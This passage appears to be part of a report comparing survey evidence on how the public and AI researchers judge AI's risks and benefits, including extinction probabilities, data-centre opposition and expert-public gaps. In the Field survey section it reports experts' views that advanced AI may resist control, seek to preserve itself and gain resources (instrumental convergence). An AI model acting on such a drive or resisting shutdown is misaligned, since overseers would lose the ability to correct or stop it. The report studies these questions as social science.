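The Annenberg surveys measure change better because the same 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July 2026, which removes the noise from drawing a new sample. Both surveys took place before the September warnings, so they show how opinion changed over a few months of ordinary AI news.

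Overall expectations barely changed. In the spring, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 39% in the summer. Among people who answered twice, the share fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Among people who answered twice, the increase was 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The entire increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%. Public First found a similar rise, from 28% in January to 41% in July, when it asked about data centres within three miles of people's homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026).

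Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, thinks this reflects growing concern about AI in general, according to *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF. The Annenberg results don't fit that explanation well, since opposition grew while general concern didn't. People who never use AI are by far the most negative about it, but they were only slightly more opposed than heavy users, at 64% compared with 60%. That gap should be much larger under another possible explanation, that people who already disliked AI had found something nearby to oppose.

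Local causes seem more likely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits for large data centres in New York and Texas. Two surveys can't show which of these mattered, or whether the protests caused the opposition or resulted from it.

### Films, news and ignorance

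Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, argue that lack of education about AI is a main cause of the fear that it threatens humanity's existence. They also blame exaggerated news coverage and films such as *I, Robot*. They offer no new data, and two of them work for Holistic AI, a company that sells checks on AI systems. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also blamed Hollywood and science fiction for distorting the public's picture of AI.

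The experiments above used headlines and articles, so they can't show how films affect people's views. Films might reduce fear. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that blockbusters make an AI takeover seem like fiction. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the extinction statement, a few dismissed it as science fiction.

The Zurich experiments show that alarming news headlines can raise the danger people see in AI. It is less clear whether real coverage is alarming. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* reports that earlier studies found coverage more positive than negative. A large study cited in *The guarded engagement loop* found that most headlines about AI were neutral, and that more of the rest were negative than positive.

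Annenberg found no link between hearing more about AI and being more negative about it, once it took account of how much people used AI. We would not expect this if news coverage were the main cause of fear. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that media habits and political ideology predicted Americans' views of climate science much better than their views of AI. But *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites research in which people who paid more attention to AI content saw greater economic risks, though worried people may simply read more about AI. Even a strong effect of news on fear wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken, because accurate reports of real dangers can also frighten people.

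The evidence on ignorance is more mixed. In the 2018 survey, 58% of people with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of people without it, and the difference remained after Zhang and Dafoe controlled for other traits. Heavy AI users in the Annenberg survey were also less negative than non-users of the same age, education, income and party.

But people who know more about AI don't always fear it less. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. In Annenberg's summer survey, 89% of adults under 30 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 47% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 69% and 30% of people aged 65 and over. At Harvard, attendees who knew the arguments well arrived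 about as worried as those who didn't.

People's answers also vary with their values. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that Americans' concern about AI was related to their experience with chatbots, their trust in science, and whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. Two people who know the same facts can disagree about how much proof of safety a company should provide before releasing a product.

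The four neutral packets in the experiment by Hou and colleagues come closest to testing the ignorance theory directly, because they were in effect short lessons on how AI works. People who read them became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.05 to 0.13 points. Some of that may be due to the choice of articles, which included an OpenAI press release and an Nvidia blog post. People also learned about AI from the packet on dangers, but they became more negative, and their views shifted three to eight times as much.

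## What AI experts say about the danger

In an October 2023 survey of published AI researchers, 47% of those asked about extinction gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause it or something about as bad. In summer 2024, another team asked thousands of published AI researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, but citing either one alone would be misleading.

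### The AI Impacts forecasts

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most detailed figures are from 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had not yet published the 2024 results when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

For that survey, an expert was anyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and drew 738 people, a response rate of 17%.

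Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to answer questions about it, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team also offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, to test whether money would attract people less interested in the subject. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

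For one question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

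Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions didn't ask anyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
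| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column can't be the share who gave *more than* 10%, though people often quote it that way and the paper does so in one place. If 51% had answered above 10% on the control question, its median would also be above 10%.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the mean answer to the control question was 3.2 points higher, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with samples this large. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

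On the question with five outcomes, the mean estimate for "extremely bad" was little more than half the mean for extinction. It should have been higher, since "extremely bad" presumably covers extinction and more, and respondents were told to assume very powerful AI. Having to divide 100% among the outcomes may have reminded people of everything else that could happen. Some may also have imagined machines that ran the world kindly, and so not counted disempowerment as extremely bad.

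Researchers' forecasts of AI progress depend on wording too. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to defend. The probabilities of extinction are therefore best read as rough expressions of concern.

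### How opinion changed between surveys

AI experts' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. From 2016 to 2023, their median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 70%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most of that change happened between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

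It's less clear whether researchers became calmer between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean probability they gave to extinction from future AI advances barely rose, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

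Researchers saw a serious risk but didn't agree on a remedy. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. More than half (55%) thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, though a researcher can think the public fears the wrong things and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

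### Median, mean and share above a threshold

A headline writer could take "5%", "16%" or "nearly half" from the first row of the table, and all three would be accurate. A small invented example shows why they differ. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30%, 50%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, or 12%. Four of the nine answers (44%) are at least 10%, but only two (22%) are more than 10%.

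Changing one or two answers affects each measure differently:

| Change | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12% | 44% |
| The most worried researcher says 95% instead of 50% | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| The two who said 10% say 9% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| The one who said 5% says 10% | 10% | 13% | 56% |

A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, which is why it was about three times the median for extinction from AI advances in the real survey. The median doesn't depend on how high those answers are. But because many people answer in round numbers, it can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. The share of people who answer above a threshold can jump in a similar way if the threshold is a popular answer, as 10% probably is.

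Whether to use the mean, the median or a threshold share depends on the purpose. If you gave each of the nine researchers an equal chance of being right, your own estimate should be the mean, 12%. If you suspected that the highest answers were careless, the median would be safer. A threshold share shows how common serious concern is, but not how large the risk is.

None of these measures shows a consensus. The middle half of the researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI advances spanned 19 percentage points. Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers think there's a 5% chance, which makes it sound as if they had agreed on a number.

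### Other groups of forecasters

Estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. Several results below come from earlier surveys that *Thousands of AI Authors* reviews. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 524 machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence | Median 2% |
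| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence | Median 5%; 38% gave 10% or more |

The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were much gloomier. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI describes them as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. An exercise to forecast AI progress is also likely to attract people who expect a lot of it.

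The tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of extinction risk eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but those involve events that happen often enough to check, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. There were also few experts, and the 95% interval for their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a newer panel, mainly about the size of AI's effects. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, the top level of the scale, and a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture. Those who had also answered in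 2025 had raised their expectations slightly. But an effect that large could be very good or very bad, and someone who expects a good result on balance may still see a real chance of catastrophe.

That panel's forecasts of AI progress already looked too slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, the evaluator METR put one of Anthropic's models at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress that experts expected by December had happened by May. This suggests that the world may have less time to prepare than they assume, though it doesn't show that they underestimate the danger.

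### One worry each

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London. The team used a large online archive to find people who had written AI papers, emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. It defined experts more broadly than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

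Their open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. No single worry dominated:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

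Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. "Malicious use" here means deliberate harm, while "misuse" covers incorrect or inappropriate use, so it is not limited to people doing harm with AI.

The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. An answer about AI that doesn't share human values was probably counted under "alignment and control", even if the respondent feared that such a system might kill everyone. Three more categories covered human disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety. Together, the five categories make up 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. That is a generous upper limit, because some answers may be counted twice and others were vague, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

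Ananya Karanam, the team's main coder, also acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story", because more researchers worried about controlling advanced AI.

This is consistent with the forecasts. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity this century and a 90% chance that fake videos will disrupt an election in her country within five years, and name fake videos as her main worry. If she ranked the two by expected deaths, extinction would come first, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. But few people choose their main worry that way. In The Argument's poll, too, most voters who thought extinction likely didn't rank AI among their top two issues.

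Many experts may see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment from AI and still name another worry. If the London respondents had the same views as the AI Impacts respondents, 47% of them would see that much risk. Even if everyone whose answer fell into the five related categories belonged to that 47%, at least 35% of all respondents would both see that risk and name another worry.

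The AI Impacts survey contains better evidence that most of the contrast comes from the questions rather than the people. It also asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%) and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%). When asked about concern instead of probability, its respondents ranked misinformation and malicious use near the top, much as the London respondents did.

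The open-ended answers show that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think of first. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their own results make that doubtful, because 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. Many researchers may expect artificial general intelligence but worry about AI's ordinary uses in the meantime.

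### Whether technical researchers should be concerned

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. About 10% of the people emailed responded. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

That is easy to agree with, because here too someone can be concerned about a very small risk. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These people may think the risks deserve attention but get too much of it, although some may have agreed with both only because people tend to agree with survey statements.

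Field found that experts' opinions clustered into two views. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the risks. Other experts saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

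Experts who knew more about safety research were more likely to hold the second view. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources, and only 21% of experts knew it well or fairly well. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

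Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, and accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worried people may also seek out safety research, rather than become worried by reading it. And the sample included a few professional safety researchers, who know these terms. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics. A few people like this could produce much of a correlation that small.

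Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other powerful technologies, and their views hardly changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, we might expect a larger effect, though people learn little about a field from one passage.

### The risk specialists

People who work on AI's risks give the highest numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

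For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm over the next five years. They considered one future in which companies and governments add no new safeguards and another in which they take practical, cost-effective steps. Without new safeguards, five risks had the highest average level of harm, and the experts gave them these average chances of catastrophe:

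| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

With practical safeguards, the chances for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to about 12%. All 24 risks stayed above 5%.

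These figures look far more alarming than the AI Impacts results, but "catastrophic" means something much milder than extinction. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or very serious damage to rights or democracy would qualify. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

The percentages can't simply be combined. Experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But one disaster could count under several risks, such as a cyberattack by a system with dangerous capabilities, so the combined chance could be much lower. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts to estimate it.

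The way Saeri and colleagues chose experts probably raised the estimates. People could nominate themselves, and someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to make a career of studying its risks. The figures are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them considerably. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than others and have no record of accurate forecasting.

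When the experts instead picked the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Deliberate harm also came first in the London survey, and the public also worries more about misuse than about AI acting alone. But the experts gave the two risks almost identical probabilities, so they don't seem to think that misuse is clearly the greater danger.

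### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe AI could destroy humanity. To answer some of them, researchers had to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

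But the assumption can't explain the main results. It applied to the question with five outcomes but not to the three about extinction, and respondents gave higher answers to those three. Dietterich's broader objection is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is a serious possibility, and a researcher who had never considered it may feel that 0% is a rash answer.

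*Thousands of AI Authors* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. Both replies are reasonable, but nobody has repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

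Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. The question about humans failing to control AI did name a general cause, and respondents gave higher probabilities for it, so more detail wouldn't necessarily have made them less worried.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The criticism is fair when a headline reports only the median, but less fair to the survey itself, which published the full spread of answers and also asked about misinformation, inequality and other present concerns. Open questions can also hide researchers' views, since someone who names fake videos as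 a concern hasn't said whether extinction is likely.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts receives money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously, and some of the researchers invited may have recognised the organisation's name. Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought only a little, or very little, about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. In addition, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people dropped out on reaching the alarming questions.

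Still, a 15% response rate leaves room for error. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. That nine-point difference is quite possible, but it would have to be much bigger for serious concern to be rare among AI researchers.

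The London survey is more exposed to this problem. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from about 4% of those invited. The researchers offered no payment and left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts criticises them for not reporting any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed. None of this shows which way the results are biased. The two surveys agree on misinformation and malicious use, which makes a large bias on those topics less likely.

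Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before answering, and wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are rough, and thinks they should often lead to more dedicated analysis rather than directly to action. But she argues that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide how strictly to regulate AI.

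## Experts and the public asked the same questions

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something about as bad. These figures don't show whether the public is more worried than the experts, because the first is the share of people who are concerned and the second is an estimate of probability. If everyone on Earth thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and found that alarming, a poll about concern would find that 100% were concerned, while a survey asking for the probability would get a median answer of 5%.

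Experts' and the public's probability estimates can be compared fairly only if both groups answer the same question at about the same time. The American public's median estimate in 2023 was 1% in one poll and 15% in another, so the researchers' 5% is either five times the public's figure or a third of it.

### Pew's paired surveys

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to asking experts and the public the same questions. In August 2024 they surveyed 5,410 American adults from the Pew Research Center's probability panel, and between August and October they put many of those questions to 1,013 AI experts.

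Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences from 2023 and 2024 and looking up email addresses for those living in the United States. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so a philosopher who studies biased hiring software could count as an expert. AI Impacts uses a narrower definition, which requires a publication at a leading technical venue. Nobody knows the make-up of the AI profession, so Pew couldn't weight the expert sample to match it, and the results describe only the experts who answered.

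| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
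| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| I want more control over AI in my life | 57% | 55% |
| The government is more likely to regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Members of the public were more often unsure than experts, but that doesn't explain the gap. Among those who expected either a positive or a negative effect on the country, about 79% of experts and 33% of the public chose positive. That 46-point gap is wider than the 39-point gap in the full samples.

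The two groups disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Among experts, 74% thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public, a gap of 57 points. The gap on major harm to humans was 15 points. "Major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so this gap doesn't measure how much they disagree about extinction.

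Experts were at least as worried as the public about some harms. Among experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were this concerned about biased decisions. More experts (61%) than members of the public (50%) expected AI to harm elections.

The two groups disagreed more about jobs. Over half the public (56%) was highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs, compared with a quarter of the experts. Yet in both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. Experts were far more likely to expect losses among truck drivers (62% compared with 33%) and lawyers (38% compared with 23%), and less likely to expect them among teachers. Overall, 19% of experts expected more jobs and a third expected little difference, so many of them must think that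 AI will destroy some kinds of work and create others.

Both groups wanted more regulation, but 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Most of each group also had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (59% of the public and 55% of the experts).

These surveys are two years old, but a newer one suggests that experts are still optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, nearly the same as Pew's 56%, although the institute chose its experts differently.

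### Divisions among the experts

Male experts were much more optimistic than female experts. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The men were also more likely to feel more excited than concerned (53% compared with 30%) and to think they would one day trust AI with important decisions (58% compared with 30%). Men in the general public were also more positive than women, but the gap was smaller (22% compared with 12%).

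McClain and colleagues' figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%. So the shortage of women among AI experts explains roughly six points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general population.

Part of the difference between male and female experts could be due to their fields. If women were more common at the conferences on ethics and identity than at those on engineering, they may have been more cautious because of what they study.

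Experts' answers differed less by where they worked, except when the question was about companies. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. But 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### Seventy-one things AI might do

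*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, by Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, uses 71 short statements, each describing something AI might do or become within ten years. These are more specific than a general question about AI, which leaves people to decide for themselves what it covers. The public sample was 1,100 members of a German panel, chosen to resemble the population. The 119 experts were academics, mostly in Germany, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and lists of recent authors and speakers. Qualifying as an expert required only more than a year's experience and at least basic knowledge of AI.

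Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements. They judged how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of +20 means only that answers leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that the development had a 20% or 60% chance.

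| Statement about the next ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Overall value: experts | Overall value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | −78 | −43 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
| AI destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
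| AI improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25 | +13 | −4 | −20 |

Experts were much more confident than the public that AI wouldn't destroy humanity within ten years. The two groups reached opposite conclusions about loss of control. Both rated criminal misuse as far more likely than any of the disasters in which AI acts alone. In an American study described in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), voters likewise considered AI's large-scale risks to society more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

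Only about 25 experts rated each statement, because each participant saw 15 of the 71. With a typical spread of answers, each expert average has a margin of error of about ±26 points. The 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is well outside that margin, but many of the smaller differences in the full list could be due to chance.

The public gave the destruction of humanity an oddly mild value score of −43, which means that quite a few people didn't rate it as clearly negative. (Brauner and colleagues write that the public was more negative than the experts about this statement, but their own table shows the reverse.) Careless answers would pull every average towards zero, which would also make the public seem to find extinction more plausible than it does.

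Careless answers could have exaggerated the gap between the public's and experts' likelihood scores, but they probably didn't create it. If attentive members of the public valued the destruction of humanity at −81, as the experts did, and careless answers averaging zero pulled the public's average up from there, about 46% of the public's answers were careless. The attentive people's average likelihood score would then have been about −37, still far above the experts' −76.

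### How each group trades risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly each person's view of AI's overall value depended on the risks and benefits they saw:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If the perceived risk of some use of AI rose by ten points, its perceived benefit would have to rise by about three points for experts, and about five for the public, to leave the overall value unchanged. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight, and treat this as one of the main differences between the groups.

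But the gap in overall value comes almost entirely from how much risk and benefit each group sees, not from the different weights. On average, the public scored AI's risk at 34.7 and its benefit at −5.2, while the experts scored them at 19.3 and 15.3. Putting the public's scores into the experts' equation gives a value of about −20, which matches the public's actual answer. Putting the experts' scores into the public's equation gives roughly zero, slightly more positive than the experts' own −4.

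Perceived benefit also explains most of the difference between the groups here. With the experts' weights, the difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 13 of the 16 points between the groups, and the difference in perceived risk for about 3. With the public's weights, the figures are about 14 and 6. Experts give risk less weight than the public does, but this difference nearly disappears when Brauner and colleagues compare average ratings across the 71 statements instead of across people.

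These equations can't show what causes what. Someone who likes AI may rate it as useful, safe and good without weighing its benefits against its risks. That seems especially likely among the public, whose ratings of benefit and overall value correlated at 0.87.

### The British comparison

The University College London team behind the 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers borrowed some of its questions from surveys of the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the answers with those from a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* gives the researchers' answers in more detail:

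| AI has | Researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 54% | 14% |
| About equal benefits and risks | 33% | 43% |
| More risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |

The researchers came from 92 countries, so nationality could explain some of the difference. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the British researchers with the rest and found no substantial differences.

Again, the disagreement was mainly about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Some of that 36% may have had no firm opinion, since only 28% of the public said the risks were greater than the benefits. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. After those, the public worried about worse customer service, and the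 researchers about people spending less time with each other.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard that sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into types. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were positive, compared with 4% of the public, and 10% were sceptical, compared with 25%. If the sceptics saw high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, about half of each group saw high risks, but 62% of the scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public.

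The surveys in the United States, Germany and Britain used different samples and questions, but all found that experts and the public differ most on AI's benefits. Many experts are worried too, but they expect greater benefits in return for the risk, so it is misleading to describe the public as frightened and the experts as calm.

### Does knowledge explain the gap?

*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the London survey, found that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning they attribute mistrust of AI to ignorance.

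Experts know more about AI than the public, and their experience of using it could strongly affect their views. In Pew's surveys, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had, 61% of experts and 33% of the public had found chatbots extremely or very helpful. People who have found a tool helpful will probably expect more from it, which would explain why the two groups differ mainly on AI's benefits. However, AI use at work has grown considerably since 2024, and Pew's measure of public concern has hardly moved.

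Male and female experts differ by 27 points on AI's effect on the country, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation. A college education isn't enough to produce optimism either. About two-thirds of the local American officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023 had at least a college degree, yet most expected AI to affect jobs and inequality negatively. However, those officials felt poorly informed about AI.

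Knowledge may also explain only part of the gap between experts and the public on other technologies. Brauner and colleagues cite a comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, in which the two groups differed in values as well as knowledge. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, short lessons about AI made readers only slightly more positive about it. If basic misunderstandings were the main source of public pessimism, the lessons should have had a larger effect, even though a few pages can't replace years of study.

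### Personal stakes

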